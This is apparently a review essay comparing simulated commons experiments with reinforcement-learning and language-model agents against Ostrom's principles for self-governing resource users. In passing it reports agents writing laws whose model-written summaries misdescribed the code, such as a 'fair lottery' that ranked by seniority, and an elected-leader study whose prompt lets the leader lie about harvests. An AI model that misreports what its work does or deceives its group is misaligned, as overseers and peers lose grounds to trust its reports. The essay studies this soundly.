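When the multiplier *m* is 0.75, six agents that each contribute 10 tokens get back only 7.5 each. The evolved constitution still required them to contribute everything, and they did. The agents that wrote their own rules could see the value of *m* and avoided this mistake. This supports Ostrom's case for letting the people who know the local conditions change the rules.

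Voted rules also did slightly better than no rules at every value of *m*, even though nothing enforced them. Talk without enforcement also helped people in laboratory experiments.

### Penalties for an official who did not exist

Agents in the public goods game could spend 1 token to take 3 from another agent. The evolved constitution instructed them to do this to anyone who contributed less than 10. Niranjani and colleagues found that none of the 30 self-governing groups across the three settings adopted such a rule.

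In 29 of the 30 groups, the agents' final rules included penalties that an administrator was supposed to impose. One group in the building game voted to cut the resource share of members that contributed too little, assign them mentors, and have an overseer keep track. One public goods group declared that contributions outside a certain range would be "automatically adjusted". But the program had no such administrator, and its overseer only eliminated agents. As Niranjani and colleagues point out, agents read the rules and decided whether to comply.

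One proposed explanation for the absence of peer punishment is that the agents were reluctant to make rules punishing their own members. This doesn't fit well with the 29 groups that voted for such penalties. A simpler explanation is that the agents wrote the kind of rule found in company handbooks and public policy, where somebody else handles enforcement. Ostrom's irrigators could not have neglected enforcement for long, because people would soon have stopped taking a fine seriously if nobody collected it.

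Niranjani and colleagues also think that punishment explains much of the advantage of evolved rules. Yet their appendix reports zero conflict in every run of the public goods game, where conflict is the share of tokens spent on punishment. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the agents may have contributed 10 tokens because the first rule in their prompt required it. Testing the evolved constitution without its punishment rule would help distinguish these explanations, but they report no such run.

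### Laws written as code

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) introduces GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of GovSim with all three additions that collective choice requires. Agents write laws as short computer programs, and a law that passes runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. After each harvest, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. A full lake of 100 can therefore lose 50 fish per round and recover. Each agent needs 7 fish per round. An agent that catches fewer must make up the difference from its savings or starve.

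After fishing, the agents discuss the state of the lake, and each may propose a law. A law can limit catches, change penalties for excess catches, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member from the game. The program tests each proposal on a copy of the lake. If a proposal breaks one of the experimenter's restrictions, for example by creating resources from nothing, the agent that wrote it gets two chances to fix it. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and decide by majority.

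Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with the same model playing all five agents in a run. Each model played five runs per condition, so each condition had 40 runs. Agents without laws could still talk. The table shows how often a group reached the end of a run without anyone starving.

| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ample: sustains 50 fish a round, when five agents need 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
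| Shrinking: just enough over the 12 rounds | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small: eventually sustains only 28 fish a round | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Law-making seems to have helped in the ample lake, but the evidence is weak. If it made no difference, there would be a 3.5% chance of a result this lopsided, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21.1%. With law-making, groups based on Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, but those based on Mistral Small 4 went from three to one. In the two poorer lakes, law-making brought no clear gain.

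The measure of success also needs careful interpretation, because it counts only starvation. A group that expels four of its five members and keeps the fifth alive counts as a success.

### What the agents passed and what they rejected

The agents proposed 2,171 valid laws across the three lakes and enacted 531 of them.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
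| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the expelled agents named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion that would take effect only later, if at all | 4.5% | 7.1% |

In the lake that is too small for the group, someone has to leave unless the group has resources from elsewhere. Rehm concludes that the agents could think of the laws that would have saved them but voted those laws down. Self-interest clearly played a part. Nearly all the expulsion laws were general rules that named nobody in their code, and the test run then showed whom they would expel. In two of the conditions with this lake, agents voted for expulsion bills they had written 39 times out of 59 when the ballot named only others, but 14 times out of 74 when it included their own name.

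The voters may also have had good reason to vote no. A full lake of this size can feed four of the five agents, so expelling one would be enough if the group acted in time. But of the 118 bills in this lake whose ballots named victims, 91 would have expelled two or more. Only one of those 91 passed. It removed four agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. It happened in the only run out of 40 in which laws kept everyone from starving.

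Rehm also tried three changes to the institutions in this lake:

- **A treasury.** With 100 units in the treasury from the start, 27.5% of runs avoided starvation. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the money. In ten of the eleven successful runs, all five members stayed.
- **Longer reasoning.** Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting also raised the figure to 27.5%, but every successful run removed members. Agents passed 62.0% of all proposals, compared with 23.6% without the longer reasoning. GPT-5.4 Nano groups alone passed 29 of the 47 expulsion laws.
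- **A dictator.** When one agent could enact laws without a vote, 15.0% of runs succeeded, which is not a statistically significant improvement on 2.5%.

The dictators should have done much better if voting had been the only obstacle. But Rehm notes that they also enacted fewer laws than the voters (3.27 per run against 3.73), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting. The treasury result is easier to interpret, and it shows that a group with something to share can avoid a choice it is bad at making.

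### The same clause on two ballots

To study the votes more closely, Rehm took a conservation law from one of the runs. It limited catches when the lake was low and removed any agent that couldn't meet its needs. He varied the stock level at which the law applied. At one setting the removal was immediate, and the ballot named the agent that would be removed. At the other it was deferred until a future crisis, and the ballot showed no effects. Voters approved the law 8.3% of the time when the removal was immediate and 54.7% of the time when it was deferred.

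A second experiment separated the timing from the name.

| Removal takes effect | Ballot names the agent | Ballot doesn't name it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9.3% approved | 15.0% approved |
| Later, if the stock falls low enough | 33.0% approved | 55.0% approved |

In two thirds of the deferred cases, the voters mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so they had not simply overlooked it. Showing them the full code instead of a summary lowered approval of both versions but did not eliminate the difference in approval between them.

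Rehm finds it striking how much the presentation of the choice matters. Part of the difference is reasonable, though, because one law removes a member today, while the other removes a member only if the stock falls to 10 fish. In the live runs, agents enacted 66 expulsion laws whose ballots named nobody, and only 24 of those laws were in runs that later removed anyone. People also usually agree on penalties before they know who will suffer them, as when a village makes banishment the penalty for persistent theft.

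Other votes are harder to defend as considered choices. In a separate test, voters saw a law that would remove one named agent from a lake able to feed only four. With no further guidance, they accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The first note also endorsed hard choices and promised a reward, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit. Agents whose votes depend so heavily on one paragraph don't have much of a position of their own, although a farmer's vote might also change after a moving speech.

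Another note required due process, meaning a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. It lowered approval for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, from 50.0% to 22.5%, while a note saying that the removed agent would not survive lowered it by only 10 points. Rehm takes this to mean that procedure deters the agents more than the death of a peer. But the due process note permitted removal only under those conditions, and the bill met none of them, so agents that rejected it may simply have been following the rules. The result is still useful because it shows that agents often apply a procedural rule when they have one, even though they don't have to.

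### Voting for a law and understanding it

Some enacted laws did not do what their authors said. The law that removed four agents was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. Another added money to poor agents' accounts without taking it from the treasury. It passed the test run because no agent was poor at the time, but once one was, the program would cancel the payment because it created resources from nothing. A third passed unanimously after the ballot showed all five agents as active, and two rounds later it removed four of them.

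Villages also pass bad laws, but the voters here had an extra handicap because in the live game they saw only a summary and a list of immediate effects, not the code. The same model wrote the summary and played the agents, so a misunderstanding could pass from author to voter without anyone having a reason to check.

Rehm's results also don't show whether it matters who makes the law. He compared groups that could make laws with groups that had none. In the ample lake, a catch limit imposed by the experimenter might have helped just as much. Ostrom and others have argued that people follow rules more willingly when they helped make them, but willingness matters less here because the program enforces every law perfectly and without guards.

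### Who wrote the rules for making rules?

The agents in GovSim-SelfGovern wrote their own operational rules, such as catch limits and payments to the poor. Rehm wrote the collective-choice rules, which gave every agent one vote and required a majority. The agents could not decide to require unanimity or give one member a veto. Rehm notes that he did not test other voting thresholds or constitutional amendments.

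Agents could change who voted by expelling a member, which removed both the member and its vote from the game. This gave them a small share in constitutional choice.

The experimenter also influenced the laws through the list of things a law could change. Every proposal prompt listed a "catch_cap" for each agent, a penalty rate, a treasury and a switch for removing members. An agent that proposes a catch limit after reading this list has chosen a quota without inventing the idea. The list has no entry for a guard, a judge or a rotation of fishing sites. Agents could perhaps produce a rotation by changing catch limits from round to round, but the lake has no separate sites to rotate between. Rehm's approach still gives agents far more freedom than a menu of ready-made institutions, since they can combine these elements in any way code allows.

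By the four questions used here, the right to make rules and the procedure for making them were built in, but the agents chose the content. Passing laws was optional, and some groups passed none. There is weak evidence that the harvest in the ample lake was smaller when agents couldn't legislate. In the other two lakes, the agents could govern themselves but mostly did not learn to do so well enough to survive.

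It is unclear whether the agents learned anything. The models' neural networks did not change during any of these experiments, so the agents could learn only from their record of past rounds. In the lake that was too small, agents enacted their first law in the first round in 66 of the 120 runs with voting, when they had fished only once. Those laws must have come largely from what the models had read before the game began. Kumar and colleagues' search improved over many runs, but the outside program did the learning, not the agents.

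Reinforcement learners have no such reading to draw on, and none of them wrote a law in the studies described here. Those that signed contracts came closest. The language models can write laws, but they have had little time to learn which ones work. The fishers at Alanya needed more than a decade of trial and error to work out their rotation. Rehm's agents had 12 rounds, and when a lake collapsed, the next group started with no memory of it.

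## What follows from leaving out courts, outside authority and higher levels?

When Rehm's language-model agents voted a member off the lake, the decision was final. The expelled agent could not argue that the voters had misread the law, ask for a second hearing, complain to a government or appeal to a larger association of lakes. Ostrom's last three principles cover such options, and designers of simulated commons have mostly left them out. This omission also affects how much we can learn from the results on the other five principles.

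### Fighting and settling

Learning agents readily get into conflicts. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, they learned to fire at each other even though hitting another agent brought no direct reward.

Settling a conflict takes more. Suppose, as an invented example, that a guard reports a farmer for opening her gate before her turn, and she answers that the guard's watch was fast. A court can help only if the village has three things:

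- a fact that the parties can disagree about, here the time at which the gate opened;
- a hearing, where she can bring evidence to somebody other than her accuser;
- a judgment that changes what happens next and that a later judgment can reverse, so that she gets her fine back if the watch turns out to be wrong.

Most harvesting games don't even have a fact to dispute, because the program records who took what and bases penalties on what actually happened. In Köster and colleagues' berry game, it correctly marks every agent that eats a taboo berry and automatically takes 20 points from any agent that hits an unmarked neighbour. No agent can be harmed by a false report, so a court would have nothing to decide. In the orchard game, the beam can hit a bystander, who then sits out 25 steps no matter what the shooter was aiming at.

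People who agree on what happened can still disagree about what the rule means. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom pointed out that even users who made a rule together may interpret it differently. She thought quick local hearings were useful partly because the whole community learns the outcome, which prevents some of the quarrels that wear down trust. A computer runs a law written as code in only one way, but the voters may have believed it did something else. Rehm's agents, for example, passed a "fair lottery" that was not a lottery. Without a judge to hold the law to its description, they could only repeal it, and the agents it had removed could no longer vote.

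### What "peace" measures

Perolat and colleagues reported a measure called peace alongside the harvest, equality and sustainability. For *N* agents in an episode of *T* steps, it is

(*N* · *T* − steps that agents spend out of the game) / *T*,

or the average number of agents in play. Twelve agents that never get hit score 12, and twelve that each take ten hits in a 1,000-step episode score 9.

This measure counts absences, which are only one result of conflict. Missed shots don't lower the score, and neither does fear, so a group in which one armed agent has taught the other eleven to avoid its corner could score close to 12. In Hughes and colleagues' orchard, a hit reduces the target's reward but leaves the target in play, so the measure would stay at its maximum however often the agents hit each other.

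A rise in peace therefore can't show that agents have settled anything, because a surrender reduces firing just as an agreement does. To tell which happened, one would have to know what two agents were fighting over, whether both had some share of it afterwards, and whether they fought over it again.

### Appeals in code and on paper

In Pitt and colleagues' simulated institution, a member that received a penalty could appeal to the head. Adding appeals to the first five principles raised the total that agents took from the pool by just under 3%, though a very few pools then ran dry. Appeals make sense in that world because some members took the wrong amount by mistake. But the programmers wrote the procedure, so no agent had to discover that appeals were worthwhile. The role of head was also fixed from the start. Unlike the head in the simulation, the head of the canal in dispute at Valencia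 does not judge the case.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a much fuller procedure for software agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. Reading an entry doesn't use it up, so the store isn't a common-pool resource, but a fishery could use a similar procedure. An agent with a good enough record can dispute an accepted entry by giving a reason and evidence. A new panel that excludes the original reviewers then considers the dispute. The new panel needs a larger quorum than the original one, and removing the entry takes a stronger vote than accepting it did. Agents lose reputation for filing frivolous disputes and can file only a limited number in a given period.

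If the panel's vote is unclear or somebody contests it, the case goes to an arbiter, who considers whether the process was fair, not whether the entry is true. If somebody contests that decision too, a human administrator takes over.

Johnson discusses some difficulties that a village court would not face. Many agents keep no memory between tasks, so an agent may have no record of being punished yesterday. The system therefore can't rely on deterrence and has to restrict what the agent can do. Agents built on the same language model also tend to make the same errors, which is a particular problem for appeals because a new panel of copies may repeat the first panel's mistake.

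The sanctions and the limits on disputes are part of the protocol's design, but a simulation of the protocol did not test them. The simulation had 100 agents of seven behavioural types. Under moderate adversity, the protocol judged entries with a precision of 0.826, compared with 0.791 for a simple majority vote. Hiding votes until voting closed contributed the most. Johnson also did not test the effect of deliberating before a vote.

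### How a state can wreck or support local rules

Ostrom's seventh principle requires only that governments not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Her cases of failed and fragile commons show why even this matters.

*Analyzing Institutional Failures and Fragilities* (Ostrom, 1990) includes the case of a Sri Lankan fishery where the fishers had devised an ingenious rotation for access to the inshore waters. They kept the rotation going but lacked the power to enforce a further rule against newcomers. The rotation still spread the risk of a bad day's fishing fairly, but over more and more people, and the local fishers' profits steadily fell.

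Inland, the Sri Lankan government and foreign donors spent large sums on rebuilding major irrigation systems. Farmers were reluctant to put time and effort into systems that the central government managed. Ostrom found this problem in many forms across South and Southeast Asia. Some central reforms made things worse, but an experimental project in one large system reversed the problem by organising farmers from the ground up, without a preset plan.

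Irrigation in Nepal allows a broader comparison, because farmers run some systems and government agencies run others. Wai Fung Lam controlled for environmental differences and found that the farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water to the fields at the tail end and produced more food, as Ostrom described in her Nobel lecture. A later database of 229 systems confirmed this advantage. Richer countries have had similar trouble with government management. The inshore ground fishery in Maine declined under top-down rules based on models that the fishers did not believe, according to Dietz, Ostrom and Stern in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003).

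A government can also harm a group by not recognising it. Ostrom noted in Ingram and Hong that unrecognised groups have sometimes lasted a long time, but have had to change their rules almost entirely by unanimous consent. If they decided by majority, anyone who lost a vote could call in the authorities, who would side against an organisation they did not recognise. Unanimity takes a lot of time and bargaining, so these groups can try out fewer rules and are slower to find ones that suit the place.

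Governments can help too. In California, the people pumping too much water from a coastal groundwater basin met every month in a private water association, faced each other in court, and went to the legislature to get a special district for replenishing the basin. The users worked out the arrangements, but they relied on courts and laws the state provided.

### The authority in every simulation

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom complained that analysts often assume away the problem of compliance by supposing that an all-knowing, all-powerful outsider enforces agreements. In the long-lived cases she studied, no outside authority was present enough to enforce the rules from day to day.

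In a simulated commons, the experimenter is such an outsider, even when no agent is called a government. The experimenter makes sure that every hit removes its target, that every signed contract pays out and that Rehm's laws run each round without a guard. The experimenter also guarantees membership, so no thirteenth agent can enter an orchard built for twelve. Once play begins, the experimenter doesn't interfere, so nobody sells a fishing licence to a stranger, takes a bribe or hears a complaint from an agent that lost a vote.

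A simulation that makes apples grow back isn't doing the work of a government, since grass in a village also grows back on its own. But people in a village have to spend time and resources keeping strangers off the pasture, recording everyone's catch correctly and collecting fines. In a simulation, the program does these things without using any of the agents' time or resources.

Leaving out courts, outside authority and higher levels could make agents look better at organising themselves than they are. The Sri Lankan fishers' problem can't arise in a game with a fixed list of players, so agents that sustain a resource in such a game have solved only part of what the fishers faced. The laws in Rehm's lake need no police, so no agent can leave the policing to others.

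Leaving these out could also make agents look worse, because they can't call for help. Nearly all of Niranjani and colleagues' self-governing groups wrote penalties that relied on an administrator who did not exist. Some of those rules might have worked in a town with a clerk and a magistrate. Agents that hold a territory in the orchard also have no equivalent of the mayor and gendarmes with whom the Alanya fishers deposit their list of fishing sites.

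For reinforcement learners, the order that the environment already provides probably matters much more than the absence of officials. These agents have no rules for an official to enforce and no way to ask for one, so the absence of officials does little to explain why they fail to share an orchard. Their successes, however, depend on newcomers never entering the environment. Language models can write rules and ask for help, so their results could be biased in either direction, and none of the experiments described so far measures the size of that bias.

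The players in Janssen and colleagues' laboratory relied on the same hidden authority. Their groups had five fixed members, and a player who paid to punish someone could count on that person losing tokens. On this point, it is fairer to compare agents with those players than with the villagers of Törbel.

A visible authority can change how people behave. Ostrom's Nobel lecture describes an experiment that Cárdenas, Stranlund and Willis ran with people from ten villages who depended on local resources. Everyone first played a harvesting game without talking. Participants from five villages could then talk face to face, while those from the other five got a regulation that limited each person to the ideal amount of harvesting, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a private penalty for exceeding the limit. The participants under the regulation harvested more than those who could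 talk and had no regulation. Ostrom connected this with other findings that imposed rules can crowd out voluntary cooperation.

A selfish reinforcement learner has no voluntary cooperation to crowd out. A weak inspector adds only a small expected loss, which might reduce overuse slightly or not at all. An experimenter who tested weak inspection only on such agents could easily conclude that it was harmless.

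### A planner that taxes

Some designers have put an authority into their simulations. We can then ask whether it recognises the users' right to organise or takes their place.

Edella Schlager and Ostrom divided property into five rights, which are useful for checking this. According to the chapter in Ingram and Hong, users may have the right to enter a resource, harvest from it, manage it by regulating its use and making improvements, exclude others, and sell or lease any of these rights. Many lasting commons do without the right to sell. Schlager found that inshore fishers could organise themselves if they had the first three rights, and were better able to do so if they could also exclude others. An authority that recognises users therefore leaves at least management to them.

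Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced the AI Economist in 2020. In it, simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income, while a planner sets income tax rates and divides the revenue equally among them. The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement, so each adapts to the other. Zheng and colleagues reported that the planner found a better compromise between equality and productivity than an established tax formula did.

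The workers can respond to a tax by working less or differently, but they can't vote on it or organise an alternative. The planner that sets the tax holds the whole right to regulate, like the planner that sets fines in Zosh and colleagues' game. This setup shows what a capable ministry might do, whereas Ostrom studied how resource users govern themselves.

### An allocator for people

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained an authority and then tested it on people. (Raphael Koster also led the berry experiments, where his name appears as Köster.)

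Four people share a pool of up to 200 flowers. Each round, a "manager" gives some of the flowers to each player. The players keep part of what they get as profit and return the rest, which grows by 40% on its way back to the pool. If the manager hands out everything in equal shares, each player gets 50. Each can then keep about 14 and return about 36, and the pool is full again. A player who cares only about the present round keeps all 50, and if all four do this, the pool is left empty and never recovers.

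The players can't talk, vote or punish each other. Koster and colleagues left these options out to see what an allocation rule could achieve without them.

They compared their trained allocator with three rules from a simple family. A player who returned *c* flowers in the previous round, when the whole group returned *C*, receives

*w* · *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) · *R* · *c*/*C*,

where *R* is the number of flowers in the pool. With *w* at 1, everybody gets the same. With *w* at 0, shares are proportional to what people returned. The mixed rule sets *w* at 0.5.

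To train the allocator, the researchers recorded several hundred games with people under different values of *w*. They then trained neural networks to imitate those people and used reinforcement learning to find the allocations that gave the imitations the highest total profit. Finally, 640 new participants played for 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each rule.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | All four players still taking part | Inequality of profits (Gini) |
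|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | In all of these | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | In all of these | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | In none | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained allocator | 65% | In 55% of these | Just over 0.2 |

The equal rule gave free riders as much as everyone else, and the pool usually collapsed. Inequality is low in the first two rows mostly because everybody earned little. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so could never return anything again. Often one person was left to farm the flowers alone. Groups with the trained allocator made about 150% more profit than those with the proportional rule, which was the best of the other three.

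The allocator learned to give a defecting player nothing, typically for one to five rounds, and then make a generous offer that brought the player back in. It also shared more equally when the pool was full and punished more when the pool was low. Nobody had told the allocator to be lenient or fair, but its temporary penalties are closer to the mild ones in Ostrom's villages than permanent exclusion would be.

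Koster and colleagues next wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. It uses the same formula but sets *w* to (*R*/200)²². With 180 flowers in the pool, *w* is about 0.1, so shares are almost proportional. With 190 it is about 0.32, and only a full pool gives equal shares. In a second experiment, groups under this rule made as much profit as groups under the allocator and shared it more equally. Groups under a retrained allocator later earned somewhat more than those under the simple rule, again with more inequality. But players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

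The allocator runs the pool in place of the users. Players have no part in managing it or deciding who belongs, and they can't harvest until they are given something. They gave their opinions of the rules only after playing under them. They also couldn't talk to each other. Conversation alone greatly improved results in the token game and in Janssen and colleagues' grid, so it isn't clear how much an allocator would add for people who can talk.

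The simple rule may matter more for self-government than the neural network behind it, because villagers could understand the rule, argue about it and adopt it with changes, and they would still hold the right to regulate. Koster and colleagues hope that such findings will inform human policymakers rather than replace them.

### Leaders who need votes

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, authority comes from inside the group. The study extends GovSim with candidates whose prompts give them different attitudes, from altruistic to competitive. In each cycle, every candidate writes a policy for the shared resource, the voters read the policies in random order, and the candidate with the most votes wins. All the agents then harvest in private, discuss the result and reflect on it. The unharvested resource grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to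 its capacity.

Only the leader sees how much each agent took. It reports to the others, and in some versions the prompt allows it to lie. Rival candidates can dispute the leader's report in discussion or in their next policy, and voters can elect someone else once earlier harvest figures become available. The group therefore has something like an accusation and a hearing. An election can remove a dishonest leader, but it doesn't return any fish or clear an agent that the leader falsely accused.

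Across several capable models, elected leadership improved the groups' social welfare score by 55.4% and their survival time by 128.6%. Groups with elections did better than groups with a fixed leader or none. The comparison with fixed leaders is more informative, because a group without a leader also lacks a written policy and a harvest report, either of which might help the group no matter who supplied it. Voters most often chose candidates who aimed to maximise the group's reward, which may explain much of the advantage over a fixed leader with some other attitude.

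Of these authorities, the elected leader leaves users the most control. Voters choose the policy and can replace the leader, and every agent still decides how much to harvest. Rehm's dictators could enact laws without a vote and had no such check. But the experimenters decided who could stand for office, and voters can't abolish the office or change the voting system. Since the leader is also a member of the group, the experiment mainly tests collective choice, and it includes no outside government that could recognise or annul the elections.

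### Why one group can't have levels

Nested levels require at least two groups, each with some rules of its own, and something that affects both. Among the Philippine irrigators Ostrom describes from Robert Siy's fieldwork, each association ordinarily looks after its own canals. During an extremely dry spell, the downstream associations get the system's full flow for several nights in a row. After giving notice and getting agreement, they send teams upstream to close the other associations' outlets, and some members stay to guard them. An association needs the upper level to arrange this because the water it needs is in another association's canals.

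Different tasks also suit organisations of different sizes. In the 1970s, Ostrom and her colleagues examined policing in 80 American metropolitan areas. They found that areas with many separate departments for direct services were more efficient, although critics had called such overlapping departments chaotic. Radio communication and crime laboratories worked better with only a few providers.

Rules that work at one level can fail at another. Groundwater pumpers in San Bernardino County, California, went to court and set up a special district, as users of nearby basins had done successfully, but they kept pumping too much water. Ostrom observed that these arrangements did not work as well for a whole region as they had for a single basin.

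A simulation of twelve agents in one orchard can't represent multiple levels of government. Dividing the map into four walled regions doesn't help, because the agents in a region share no rules and no joint body decides anything for all four. Oin and colleagues' network comes a little closer because it has many small, overlapping pools, but their planner divides every pool itself, so there is still only one level of government.

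### What hundreds of agents add

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, ran much larger groups by having language models write strategies in advance. Each model received the rules of a game and an instruction to be either collective or selfish. It described a strategy in words, then turned the description into a short program that could play any number of games without calling the model again.

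In the commons game, each of *n* agents takes either 1/(2*n*) or 1/*n* of the stock in every round. If all take the smaller share, half the stock remains and the stock grows back to its full size, but if all take the larger share, nothing remains. The agents are anonymous, can't communicate and learn only how many of them took the smaller share in the previous round.

The temptation to take the larger share grows with the size of the group, because taking it always doubles an agent's catch but does less damage to the stock in a larger group. Starting from a full stock, one greedy agent among four leaves about 84% of a full stock in the next round, while one among 64 leaves about 99%.

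Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who choose a model and an attitude, play in groups, and tend to copy users who earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the researchers measured welfare on a scale from 0% (the lowest total reward the game allows) to 100% (the highest).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% |
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
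| Preventing a collective disaster | 57% | 23% |

They attribute the better results of small groups in the first two games to chance differences between groups. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of collective users, and such a group can do so well that others copy it. In groups of 64, the chance of this is practically zero, so a collective user nearly always has selfish neighbours who earn more.

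The commons collapsed when agents in large groups copied whoever earned most, in a world without any institutions. Size alone did not cause the collapse. In tests without copying, groups made up entirely of collective strategies from Claude or GPT did well at every size up to 256, though Gemini's reached only 50% in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments of such agents need reputations, communication or limits on what agents can do.

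Groups of four do much better than groups of 64 in the table, but this is not evidence for nested levels, because each of the sixteen small groups had its own resource. If they all drew on one river, the groups would face the same problem that individual agents face within a group, since any group that agreed to hold back would leave water for the other fifteen to take. They would then need a joint board like that of the Philippine associations, and the game has no action for forming one.
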